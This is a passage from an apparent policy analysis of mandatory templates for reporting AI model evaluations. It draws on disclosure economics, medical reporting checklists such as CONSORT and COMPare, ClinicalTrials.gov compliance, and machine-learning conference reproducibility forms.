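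The experiment may not apply directly to AI. A regulator or an insurer has more time and more at stake than a player in a simple game. Senders outside the laboratory can also be more forthcoming than the theory predicts. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that standard models of voluntary disclosure can't explain how often managers issue bad-news forecasts. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear lawsuits if bad news comes out late. Such motives would make OpenAI's decision to publish its "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra less surprising than it would be under Grossman's or Dye's theory.

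A column on the subject on VoxEU, a website for economic research, concludes that "policymakers should help customers to understand the sound of silence". A template is one way to do this, and it would help readers who take silence at face value. In the worked example, such a reader responds to silence by putting the chance of danger at 20% when it is really 45%. If the template's entries are truthful, the same reader still estimates 20% after seeing "Not tested", but that estimate is now correct.

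The effect of a "withheld" entry is harder to predict. The trusting reader ought to move to 50%, but the experiment doesn't show that she would, because it tested silence and not an explicit refusal. "Withheld" probably attracts more suspicion than a blank, if only because the reader can't overlook it. But a developer could easily write "withheld for security reasons" beside every embarrassing result, and readers who were too generous about silence might also be too generous about that.

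### The incentive not to test

So far the number of tests has stayed at 70. The main theoretical objection to compulsory disclosure is that this number could fall, because developers can avoid having to declare a bad result by not running the test.

The worked example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a developer cares only about how dangerous readers think its model is, and that there is no template and only bad results are left out. A developer that tests has an 80% chance of a good result, which it publishes, and readers then put the danger at zero. It has a 20% chance of a bad result, which it withholds, and readers then put the danger at 45%. Readers' estimate therefore averages 9% if the developer tests, compared with 45% if it doesn't, so it has a strong reason to test.

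The chance to bury bad results had motivated some tests, and truthful entries remove that motive. If evaluators withhold only bad results, testing leaves readers with a suspicion of zero 80% of the time and 100% the other 20%, for an average of 20%. Not testing also gives 20%. Withholding some good results changes the individual figures but not the average. Since tests cost money, a developer that cared only about readers' suspicion would stop running them.

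Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse this trade-off for firms that can pay to find out how much harm their products are likely to cause. Under mandatory disclosure, that knowledge is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]) to a firm, where h is the expected harm from the product and π(h) is the firm's profit when buyers know h. The first term is the firm's average profit when buyers know the true level of harm, and the second is its profit when they know only the average level. The difference is positive, so firms still test if testing costs less than this amount. The knowledge is worth more under voluntary disclosure because a firm can keep quiet about an unfavourable result, so more firms test.

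In Polinsky and Shavell's model, either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can turn out better. Suppose that compulsory disclosure cut testing in the worked example from 70 AI models to 40. The public would learn the names of 8 dangerous models instead of none, but it would get only 32 reassuring results instead of 56 and might avoid many safe products. Polinsky and Shavell show that the loss of reassuring results can outweigh the benefit of learning about dangerous products.

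Their model leaves out the important fact that AI developers can often fix the problems they find, as OpenAI did with the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested. This makes a fall in testing more harmful than it is in the model, because developers can't fix problems that haven't been found. But it should also make developers less afraid of testing, since they can fix a problem found early enough, test again and report the better result alongside the original.

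Earlier work by one of the two economists was more favourable to mandatory disclosure. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that mandatory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers, though buyers might need the freedom to keep silent. Developers are sellers, so this paper seems to support a template. But the firms in the later model usually can't capture the full benefit that information brings to consumers, so they tend to test too little, and the option of silence can push them towards testing the right amount. AI developers seem closer to these firms, since much of the benefit from a test for biological weapons goes to people who will never be their customers.

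Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure are equivalent if a firm must compensate consumers for all harm, however careful it was, because consumers then have no reason to worry about the risk. A developer could conceivably meet that condition for a coding tool that deletes a customer's files, but it could hardly compensate everyone affected by an engineered pandemic.

Developers may also have a fair idea of what a test would show before they run it. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* considers owners who already know more than buyers before investigating, and finds that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome. Such prior knowledge also changes what "Not tested" means. Suppose that developers skip the test for half of the dangerous models but only a quarter of the safe ones, because engineers have already seen worrying behaviour. Evaluators still test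 70 models out of 100, but 10 of the 30 untested ones are now dangerous. A truthful "Not tested" then implies a 33% chance that the model is dangerous, instead of 20%. Third-party evaluators would not prevent this, since a developer that suspects its model would do badly on loss of control can give Larkfield only eight days, and Larkfield can then truthfully write that it had too little time.

The damage this does depends heavily on how readers respond to "Not tested". Take the case of an untested model with a 20% chance of being dangerous. If customers and regulators will accept a 30% chance, the model always passes without a test, and testing can only reduce its chance of passing, so developers will often report "Not tested". If readers insist on less than 10%, the model always fails without a test, and testing gives the developer an 80% chance of success.

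A regulator could also make the tests compulsory. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should require firms to disclose whatever they found, because the requirement would no longer discourage firms from testing. They doubt that governments know enough to do this well. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance over 30 minutes, but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

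The same thing could easily happen with an AI rule. A regulator might require a cyber test with 50 specified exercises, and a developer that preferred not to know its model's full abilities could run them with poor prompts and few tools, then truthfully enter a low score under "Result". Writing a good requirement is harder for AI than for mattresses because AI capabilities change so quickly. A year of completed templates would still help a regulator decide which tests to require, since repeated entries of "Not tested" would show which risk domains developers and evaluators weren't testing.

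## Did CONSORT and other journal checklists reduce selective reporting?

Medical journals have asked researchers to follow reporting checklists for about thirty years, so there is far more evidence on whether checklists work in medicine than in AI. The best known is CONSORT, which covers randomised trials, where patients are assigned to treatments by chance. Journals that endorse CONSORT tend to publish fuller descriptions of how researchers ran their trials, but there is much less evidence that it stops researchers from leaving out results. A team based mainly in Oxford checked 67 trials in five leading journals, all listed as CONSORT endorsers, and found that researchers had left out about two in five of the outcomes they had planned to report, without disclosing this in the published reports.

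An outcome is something researchers measure to judge a treatment, such as deaths within a year. Most trials have one or two primary outcomes, which carry the most weight, and a longer list of secondary ones. Suppose researchers testing a heart drug plan to count heart attacks as the primary outcome, find no difference, and then notice that blood pressure at six weeks looks better in the drug group. If blood pressure was one of twelve secondary outcomes and the drug does nothing, there was a 46% chance that at least one of the twelve would show a statistically significant difference (assuming independent measurements and the usual 5% threshold). A report that presents blood pressure as the main result and omits heart attacks would make a useless drug look promising. To prevent this, researchers are supposed to specify their outcomes in a protocol or public registry before the trial starts.

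### Which CONSORT items force an answer

Two 1994 initiatives to improve trial reports led to the first CONSORT statement in 1996, which was revised in 2001 and 2010. In *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) set out the current version, a list of 30 items running from the title to the limitations. They surveyed more than 300 people, mostly researchers, then settled disputed points with 30 invited experts. They added an item on how researchers defined and assessed harms, and rewrote the item on changes to the trial to explicitly cover unplanned outcomes and analyses.

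The checklist comes with a diagram that must account for every participant from enrolment to analysis. In a hypothetical trial, researchers assign 100 patients to a drug. Five move away and three drop out because of side effects, so the diagram should show 92 in the final analysis of that group. If it shows 88, a reader can tell from the report alone that four patients are unaccounted for.

Outcomes have no such starting total, so a report that lists nine outcomes and gives nine results looks complete even if the researchers planned twelve. CONSORT requires a result for every planned outcome, but a reader can't detect a breach without the original plan. The table shows how the relevant items differ when authors have nothing to report.

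| CONSORT 2025 item | What authors must give | If there is nothing to report |
|---|---|---|
| 19, access to the random sequence | Whether staff who enrolled or assigned participants could see it | Authors must still answer yes or no |
| 22, participant flow | Numbers assigned, treated and analysed in each group, with losses, exclusions and reasons | The numbers show that nobody left |
| 10, changes to the trial | Important changes after the start, including unplanned outcomes, with reasons | Authors can say nothing |
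| 15, assessment of harms | How researchers defined and looked for harms | Authors describe the method |
| 27, harms | All harms or unintended events in each group | The wording requires no statement that there were none |

Only item 19 explicitly requires a negative statement, though item 22 has much the same effect through arithmetic. Item 10 matters most for selective reporting, and it has the same weakness as Larkfield's missing domain, since a report that mentions no changes may come from a team that made none or from one that swapped its main outcome. Hopewell and her colleagues "encourage" authors to acknowledge anything they did not do, but that is much weaker than giving them a box they have to fill in.

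### Do endorsing journals publish better reports?

The main evidence in CONSORT's favour is a Cochrane review, part of a series of systematic reviews of medical research. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) summarised its findings in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*. They gathered 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials and compared reports on 27 measures of completeness, most of them single items from the checklist. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete than reports in other journals on 25 of the 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant at the reviewers' strict 1% level.

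Some of the five differences were large. Trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe allocation concealment adequately and 61% more likely to explain their sample size adequately. Allocation concealment keeps the staff who enrol patients from knowing which treatment comes next, so that they can't steer healthier patients towards the new drug.

Journals chose whether to endorse CONSORT, however, so those with careful editors may have endorsed it sooner and might have published better reports anyway. Some evaluations avoided that problem by comparing the same journals before and after endorsement, but reporting may have been improving everywhere during that time. Turner and her colleagues acknowledged both possibilities and rated the validity of many evaluations as low or unclear. Three of the five authors also sat on CONSORT's executive.

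A journal can endorse CONSORT without doing much to enforce it. According to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals* (Shamseer, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016), journals typically endorse the checklist through a statement in their instructions to authors, which may support, recommend or require its use. Turner and colleagues could not find out how many editors checked whether authors had complied, so the modest gains in their review may understate what a well-enforced checklist could do.

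A more recent audit also suggests that instructions alone achieve little. The publisher of the *Journal of Neurophysiology* tightened its instructions in 2016 and 2018, after an earlier audit found poor statistical reporting. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* (2023) examined 580 papers the journal published in 2019 and 2020. Several practices stayed the same or got worse, and 40% of the papers did not define a threshold for their statistical tests.

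A more important limit here is that the Cochrane review measured how completely authors described their trials, and a report can be complete in that sense but still selective. The team with the useless heart drug could get full marks for describing its outcomes by explaining exactly how and when it measured blood pressure, and in how many patients.

### What COMPare found in five leading journals

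Detecting a swapped outcome requires comparing the report with the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for every randomised trial that the five journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. As the plan, the team used a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they couldn't find one, the last registry entry from before the start date. One researcher listed the planned outcomes and searched the report and its appendices for each of them. A second checked the work, and a senior academic then repeated it. This took one to seven hours per trial.

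CONSORT allows researchers to change their outcomes as long as they disclose the change, and COMPare counted every disclosed change as correct reporting, whatever the reason.

The trial teams had specified 915 outcomes in advance, 97 of them primary. The published reports omitted 386, including 19 primary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the authors did not identify as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Authors declared only about 14% of the outcomes they added. Of the 67 reports, 58 broke the CONSORT rules on outcomes. The table gives the results by journal. A protocol counts as public only if it showed the outcomes planned before the trial.

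| Journal | Trials | Protocol public | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 19 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 7 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 3 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
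| *BMJ* | 3 | 0 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |

For each of the 58 misreported trials, the team sent the journal a standard letter that stated the discrepancies and made no accusation about motives. The journals published 23 of the letters, some only online.

Editors at the *New England Journal* rejected every letter. They wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", although the journal was listed as an endorser. They also said they lacked space to report every outcome, but this is harder to accept because the journal's articles included 63 new outcomes without declaring them as new. The editors added that any interested reader could compare the article with the registration and the protocol.

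*JAMA*'s editors objected that the letters were repetitive and lacked detail. Goldacre and his colleagues then rewrote the remaining letters to name every misreported outcome, and *JAMA* published none of those either. *The Lancet* printed most of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days, but its editors never answered when the team asked if they considered the outcomes correctly reported.

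The fullest reply came from *Annals*, whose editors published an 850-word critique and cautioned readers against relying on COMPare's assessments. They wrote that prespecification is important but it "is not an altar at which to worship", since researchers sometimes discover that an outcome they chose was a poor one. That is true, but under CONSORT, researchers can already change an outcome if they declare the change. The editors had a better point about registries, whose entries they called vague and often outdated. For one trial, the COMPare team itself found three different sets of outcomes, all from the same period, in two registries and a protocol.

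*Annals* preferred to rely on protocols. But none of its five trials had a public protocol dating from before the trial began, so outsiders could not repeat the journal's checks. When the COMPare team asked for a protocol that the journal had described as available on request, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* corrected that description, and in April 2016 it began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication. It told journalists that it had planned this requirement before COMPare raised the issue. Only one of the 58 reports, in the *BMJ*, received a formal correction to its outcomes.

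COMPare had no comparison group of journals that did not endorse CONSORT, so it can't show that the checklist had no effect. The reports might have been worse without the checklist. The samples from *Annals* and the *BMJ* are also too small to support a ranking. The team did not try to establish why outcomes went missing. Some were probably left out through carelessness or saved for a later paper, but other research suggests that not all omissions are innocent. Goldacre and his colleagues cite a 2015 systematic review that included eight studies of how switched outcomes affected statistical significance. The switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

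Even so, the finding suggests that a published standard will not stop silent omissions. These journals were among the most prestigious in medicine, had professional editors and statistical reviewers, and had endorsed a clear rule.

### Making authors fill in the checklist

Researchers have tested several ways for journals to go beyond endorsing a checklist and get authors to use it. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest of these experiments, known as IICARus, which concerned ARRIVE, a checklist for reporting animal experiments. The journal *PLOS ONE* randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts either to its normal process or to one in which it told authors to complete the checklist and give the page where they had addressed each item. Authors and peer reviewers did not know about the experiment. The journal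 accepted 672 manuscripts, and trained assessors who did not know the group assignments scored them on the checklist's 38 subitems.

No manuscript in either group complied fully. The typical manuscript met 39.5% of the relevant subitems if the journal required a checklist and 36.8% if it didn't. The only clear improvement was in descriptions of how the animals lived, such as their food and lighting, which rose from 52% to 74%. Only 3% of manuscripts with the checklist and 2% without it properly defined their primary and secondary outcomes. Requiring the checklist also added about three days to manuscripts' time in the editorial office.

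The most likely explanation is that nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. An author could enter a page number for every item without changing the paper. The journal also did not insist on receiving the checklist, and 31 of the 332 accepted manuscripts in the checklist group were accepted without one.

*Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a more convenient checklist would help. CONSORT has many extensions for particular kinds of trial, and authors may have to combine several, so the WebCONSORT site assembled the right items into one checklist. Forty-six journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a completed checklist sent authors to the site when asking them to revise a manuscript. The site randomly gave authors either the tailored checklist and a flow diagram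 or the diagram alone.

The researchers then scored the revised manuscripts on ten of CONSORT's most important and poorly reported items, plus five for each relevant extension. Authors with the checklist reported 51% of the items and the others 47%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was smaller than planned because the researchers had to exclude 127 of the 324 manuscripts, most of them for not being randomised trials. It was still informative, because the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was a gain of 10 percentage points, below the 15 the researchers had hoped for.

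Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial*, had much better results with COBWEB, a tool authors use while writing the first draft. They gave 41 master's and doctoral students the protocol of a real trial and four hours to write six parts of the methods section. For three parts, chosen at random, each student saw the CONSORT item above the text box, with bullet points explaining what to include and an example of good reporting. For the other three, students had only the text box.

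Blinded assessors scored the parts written with the tool at 7.1 out of 10 for completeness, and those written without it at 5.0. The published articles on the same trials, from two prestigious journals, scored about 5.4. Students could also earn credit for noting that information was missing from the protocol, which is similar, on a small scale, to the negative statement that a domain template requires.

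But the gain varied a lot between topics. The score for describing the trial's design rose from 2.7 to 8.1, while the score for describing its outcomes barely changed, from 6.4 to 6.1. Barnes and her colleagues point out that the outcomes score was already fairly high. The students also had no results to report and their careers didn't depend on the drug, so the experiment could only test whether people forget things, not whether they hide them.

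### What happened when *Nature* required a yes or no

The most encouraging evidence for a template comes from *Nature* and its sister journals. From May 2013, they required life sciences authors revising a paper to complete a checklist stating whether they had taken certain precautions against bias. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019), a study from the University of Edinburgh, compared papers submitted before and after the change, along with papers on similar topics from other publishers. Assessors read copies with the dates and journal names removed.

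The main measure was whether a paper on animal experiments covered randomisation, blinding, the sample size calculation and the exclusion of animals from the analysis. None of 203 papers covered all four before the change, and 31 of 189 (16%) did afterwards. In the other journals, one paper did in each period. The 16% was far below the researchers' target of 80%, though a paper had to satisfy every relevant point to count.

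Authors could comply by admitting that they had not taken a precaution, and most of the improvement came from such admissions. One precaution was blinding, which means that the person who measures the results doesn't know which animals received the treatment. Before the change, 8 of 198 papers reported blinding and 3 stated that the researchers had not used it. Afterwards, 42 of 184 reported it and 73 stated that they had not. Admissions made up even more of the improvement for sample sizes. Papers with a proper calculation went from 4 of 196 to 27 of 182, while papers that admitted to having none went from 3 to 90.

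These admissions are valuable because a reader who learns that an experiment wasn't blinded can discount its results. Before 2013, she would usually have had to guess. The figures also show that requiring an answer can change what authors disclose much more than what they do. A domain template that accepts "Not tested" as an answer should have roughly the same effect.

Of the four points, the exclusion of animals is the closest to selective reporting, because a researcher can improve a result by dropping the animals that spoil it. The share of papers reporting on exclusions rose from 14% to 31% after the change, while each of the other three points reached more than 60%. In IICARus, the share reporting on exclusions was 13% without the checklist and 14% with it.

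The *Nature* study was not randomised, and the journals may have become stricter about reporting in other ways at the same time. A general trend is an unlikely explanation because papers from other publishers showed no comparable change, but those papers came from nearly 200 journals, few of them much like *Nature*.

### The list, the checking and the outside record

IICARus and the *Nature* study both looked at animal research and involved a form that authors had to complete, but only the *Nature* study found much improvement. Hair and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to editors. *Nature* introduced its checklist as part of an organisation-wide policy with substantial editorial involvement, while *PLOS ONE* only sent an email. The main test at *Nature* also covered just four points, whereas full compliance with ARRIVE meant satisfying 38. Authors may also try harder to satisfy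 *Nature* when they are one revision away from publishing there. Timing alone can't explain the gap, since WebCONSORT also reached authors at the revision stage and achieved very little.

Two other studies support the view that checking matters. Hair and colleagues cite a 2011 randomised trial in which manuscripts improved when a journal used reporting guidelines during peer review, though the trial involved only one journal. Barnes and colleagues cite a study in which trial abstracts became more complete as soon as journals actively enforced the CONSORT rules for abstracts.

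Forms that nobody checks are also often wrong. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) compared completed CONSORT checklists with the published papers and found that the two agreed for only one study in six. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (2023) found similar mismatches in a much smaller sample of three papers with checklists. Some authors had marked the health of their animals "not relevant", which told readers nothing. A domain template that accepted "not relevant" without a reason would encourage the same response.

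Checking a report against a list can show that an item is missing or badly described, but not that the authors left out an outcome they had planned and measured, because nothing in the manuscript shows that the outcome existed. COMPare could find 386 missing outcomes only because protocols and registries had recorded them beforehand. Of the four studies of checklists, only the COBWEB experiment scored texts against trial protocols, and it measured how completely they described the methods, not which results they included. The four studies are therefore at best indirect evidence about selective reporting.

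Public records may also affect what authors do. In the COMPare figures, authors reported a larger share of primary outcomes correctly in journals whose trials more often had a public protocol, from 25% at the *BMJ* to 96% at the *New England Journal*. With only five journals, this could easily be a coincidence, and the pattern does not hold for secondary outcomes. Still, the *New England Journal* had the best record on primary outcomes even though its editors disowned CONSORT.

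A record of a trial's planned outcomes does little, though, unless somebody checks the manuscript against it. The trials that COMPare examined already had registries, and editors at *JAMA* told the team that they carefully checked manuscripts against protocols, yet 11 of the 13 *JAMA* trials had discrepancies. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) describes software meant to make the comparison routine. It takes peer reviewers through the main CONSORT items and then has them compare the primary outcome in the manuscript with the one in the registry. This is much less work than COMPare's full search, because most trials have only one or two primary outcomes.

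The outside record therefore seems to have mattered most for exposing selective reporting, and checking seems to have mattered most for getting authors to answer the questions on the list. The list itself mainly helped people who had forgotten something. A domain template has one advantage over CONSORT, because its list of domains is fixed, while CONSORT has no fixed list of outcomes. A missing domain is therefore visible on the form, much as four missing patients are visible in a flow diagram. But selective reporting is still possible within a domain. Larkfield could run six cyberattack tests, report the four that the model failed, and truthfully enter "Result". A reader could discover the other two only from a plan that Larkfield wrote before testing.

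## Do forms with mandatory fields work better than checklists?

A journal that uses CONSORT receives an ordinary article with a checklist, and editors can publish the article even if it omits something on the checklist. A form with mandatory fields has a separate field for each piece of information, and whoever runs the form won't accept it if a field is empty. A domain template would be this kind of form.

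The best evidence on forms with mandatory fields comes from medicine, where researchers often report the same trial on a government form and in a journal article. They report harms to patients much more fully on the form. But about 30% of the trials that American law very probably covers have no results on the form. At machine-learning conferences, nearly every author completes the forms, but many do so carelessly.

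### What the ClinicalTrials.gov form requires

The US National Library of Medicine runs ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry of clinical trials. Under a 2007 law, many researchers who register a trial there must post its results in tables rather than prose. Some of the tables cover adverse events, which are medical problems that arise during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused them. For each group of patients, researchers enter how many were at risk of a serious adverse event, such as one that leads to death or a hospital stay, and how many had one. For trials completed after 18 January 2017, they must also enter deaths from any cause.

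In an invented trial of a heart drug, with 100 patients in each group, the entries might look like this:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Patients with a serious adverse event | 6 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Patients with another adverse event | 31 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

On the form, researchers have to enter the number of deaths even if it is zero. "0 of 100" is a negative statement that tells the reader the researchers followed 100 patients and none died. In an article, the same researchers could write only that patients tolerated the drug well, and the reader would have to guess whether any had died.

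Researchers can also be held responsible for a false zero. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, can act against anyone who knowingly submits false or misleading information, according to the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on violations. The National Library of Medicine also reviews each entry for quality control and can return a form with obvious problems to the researchers.

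### The same trials in the registry and in journals

Riveros and colleagues (2013), in *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, searched for journal articles matching a random sample of 594 late-stage drug trials with results in the registry. They took the sample in March 2012 and found no article for 297 of the trials, even though half of those 297 had finished by about 2009.

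Riveros and her colleagues compared the registry entries and journal articles for 202 trials. The number of serious adverse events in each group appeared in 99% of the registry entries and 63% of the articles. This is stronger evidence than comparisons of journals that do and don't endorse CONSORT, because both reports cover the same trial, so differences in how careful researchers are can't explain the gap. But the registry also has no page limit, is backed by law, and has its entries reviewed, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the mandatory field alone.

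Other researchers have found the same pattern. Tang, Ravaud and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of serious adverse events posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, looked for articles on 300 trials with at least one serious adverse event in the registry, and found more events in the registry than in the articles. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, a 2016 systematic review, covered this study and 10 others like it. All 11 found more adverse events in the unpublished versions, which included registry entries and companies' internal reports. Some articles reported no adverse events, or none of a particular type, when the unpublished version contained some.

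The contrast is especially clear for hay fever and similar allergies. *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2022) covers 99 trials with posted results. All 99 entries reported serious and other adverse events, and all 17 trials recent enough to be subject to the rule on reporting deaths did so. Only 45 of the trials had a published article, and 21 of those articles reported adverse events completely.

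A form can have every field filled in and still be wrong. The 2016 review includes one study that found more adverse events in clinical study reports, the long documents that companies write for regulators, than in the registry. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (2026) compared registry entries with journal articles for 45 trials. In 14 of them, the article left out at least one serious adverse event that the researchers had posted in the registry. But the number of *patients* with a serious adverse event differed in 21 trials, and in 9 of those the article gave the higher number. Some of these differences may come from different cut-off dates or ways of counting, but the registry is not always the more complete record.

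### Trials with no results at all

All these comparisons include only trials with results in the registry, so they don't show how many sponsors (the organisations or people responsible for trials) ignored the form. By law, most sponsors must submit results within a year of the last patient's final check on the main outcome. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole registry in September 2019 and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of these trials (41%), at some point for 2,686 (64%), and not at all for 1,523. The share submitted on time had stopped rising in July 2018, about six months after the first deadlines under the current rules.

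Some of this was probably disorganisation. Sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to report than sponsors with few, which suggests that having staff who know the system matters a lot. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record of any group, with 31% reported on time, and government scientists are unlikely to have more to hide than drug companies. But some sponsors may well be hiding bad results. When the FDA wrote to late sponsors in 2026, its commissioner, Marty Makary, said that companies were suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". If bad results are more likely to be missing, a doctor who combines the results in the registry will get too favourable a picture of the drugs, even though the tables are complete.

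Sponsors who don't report are easy to find, because researchers register their trials before the results are due and the registry publicly lists whose results are due. The FDA can also fine these sponsors around $10,000 a day. A sponsor whose results were a year late could in principle owe about $3.65 million, which would be enough to make most sponsors report.

In practice the FDA hasn't collected any of these fines. *FDA nudges sponsors researchers to publish trial results*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported in 2026 that the agency had levied no fines for these violations in the previous five years. By July 2026, the FDA had listed eight formal notices of noncompliance since April 2021, and it listed no penalty for any of them. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that the agency sent two more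 in October, to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma. That is about ten notices in five and a half years, for a problem that involved more than 1,500 trials in 2019.

Outsiders can rarely tell when a developer has hidden an AI evaluation result. On ClinicalTrials.gov, they can usually tell when an entry is missing, but more than a third of the trials due to report by September 2019 still had no results, presumably because being found out had no consequences.

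On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, together responsible for more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. It announced that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. The figure was 36% in the 2019 analysis by DeVito and his colleagues, but the two analyses used different criteria, so the rate may have improved by less than these figures suggest, or not at all.

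### "Cannot be determined" in cancer pathology

When a surgeon removes a tumour, a pathologist examines it and writes a report that other doctors use to plan treatment. In a structured report, the pathologist fills in a list of required items for that type of cancer instead of describing the specimen in free prose. The list might include the tumour's size, whether cancer cells reach the edge of the removed tissue (the margin), and how many lymph nodes contain cancer. If the report leaves out the margin, the oncologist doesn't know whether the surgeon removed all of the cancer.

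Sometimes the pathologist can't answer a mandatory question. A tumour may arrive in pieces, for example, so that nobody can tell which surface was the original edge. Structured forms commonly provide an entry such as "cannot be determined" for these cases, often with space for an explanation, so that the pathologist doesn't have to guess or leave the report unfinished. The oncologist also learns from the entry that somebody looked at the margin and that looking again probably won't help. A domain template needs a similar entry for evaluators whose tests don't give a usable result.

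A busy pathologist may choose "cannot be determined" because it is quicker than a careful search. A hospital could look for this by comparing its pathologists. If one entered "cannot be determined" for 20% of breast cancer margins and four colleagues with similar specimens entered it for 2%, the hospital would have good reason to ask why. It could make this comparison only because all five fill in the same field for hundreds of similar tumours.

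### How machine-learning researchers fill in their forms

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring a reproducibility checklist in 2019. It has since become close to a form, in which authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification. The questions ask, for example, whether the paper discusses its limitations and whether it gives enough detail for others to repeat the experiments. Organisers reject papers that lack the checklist, but authors may answer "no" to a question and explain why.

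The answers are not always true. In 2019, authors said their code was available for 38.8% of NeurIPS submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer checked (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023, *Reproducibility in NLP*). More than a quarter of the claims therefore failed the check, though hurried reviewers may have missed some links.

Magnusson and his colleagues studied 10,405 completed forms from a similar checklist, used at four natural language processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Each conference's version had 17 or 18 items, such as the number of parameters in each model and a link to the data. Authors had to state whether their paper included each piece of information, but they didn't have to include it. About 63% of answers were "yes".

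The checklist may have improved the papers. In an earlier study, Dodge, Smith and others had examined 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed, and 8 of the 10 items they looked for were more common in the later forms. But the researchers had read the early papers carefully themselves, while the forms record what authors said about their own papers, so some of the increase may reflect overclaiming. In the NLP forms, 46% of authors said they linked to their code. If they overclaimed about code as much as NeurIPS authors did, the true figure was about 33%.

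Many authors did admit to gaps. In about 650 submissions, authors reported that they had gathered new data but that their paper did not describe how. When authors neither shared their new data nor described its collection, the conferences still accepted 28.9% of submissions, compared with 39.4% overall. This leniency gave authors less reason to hide gaps, which is good for a form that relies on honesty. It also gave them little reason to fix the gaps, much as a developer has little reason to run a test if customers will accept "Not tested".

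NAACL 2021 was the only one of the four conferences that allowed authors to leave items blank, so comparing it with the others gives a rough idea of the effect of requiring an answer. The table shows the share of submissions with the same answer to every item. Its last column shows the difference, in percentage points, between the acceptance rate of the all-"yes" submissions and the average for that conference.

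| Conference | Blanks allowed | "Yes" to everything | Everything blank | Acceptance of all-"yes" submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | No | 4.5% | Not possible | 9.9 below average |
| NAACL 2021 | Yes | 6.4% | 7.2% | 3.3 below average |
| ACL 2021 | No | 7.3% | Not possible | 8.2 below average |
| EMNLP 2021 | No | 7.3% | Not possible | 6.7 below average |

Papers with more "yes" answers did better with reviewers, but papers with only "yes" answers did worse than that trend would predict. Magnusson and his colleagues suspect that many of these authors were clicking through the form just to submit. At NAACL, authors could leave everything blank, and about one in fourteen did. The all-"yes" papers there were also closer to average, perhaps because some of the least careful authors had left the form blank. When a conference forbids blanks, some authors who would have skipped questions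 probably give false answers instead. The effect on all-"yes" forms looks small, since they were only slightly rarer at NAACL than at the two other conferences that year. Most authors who left everything blank would presumably have given mixed answers if forced to, and nobody knows how accurate those would have been.

A false "yes" is worse than a blank because it stops a reader from asking about the item. The damage was limited at these conferences because reviewers also had the paper. The low acceptance rates for all-"yes" submissions suggest that reviewers judged papers by their content.

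Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the forms, hoping that authors would take more care. EMNLP did so in 2025, using a newer checklist of 23 questions that also covers ethics and risks to society. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed all 3,214 forms from the main conference and its second tier of accepted papers. Jinnath and Zhao believe authors knew that their answers would become public.

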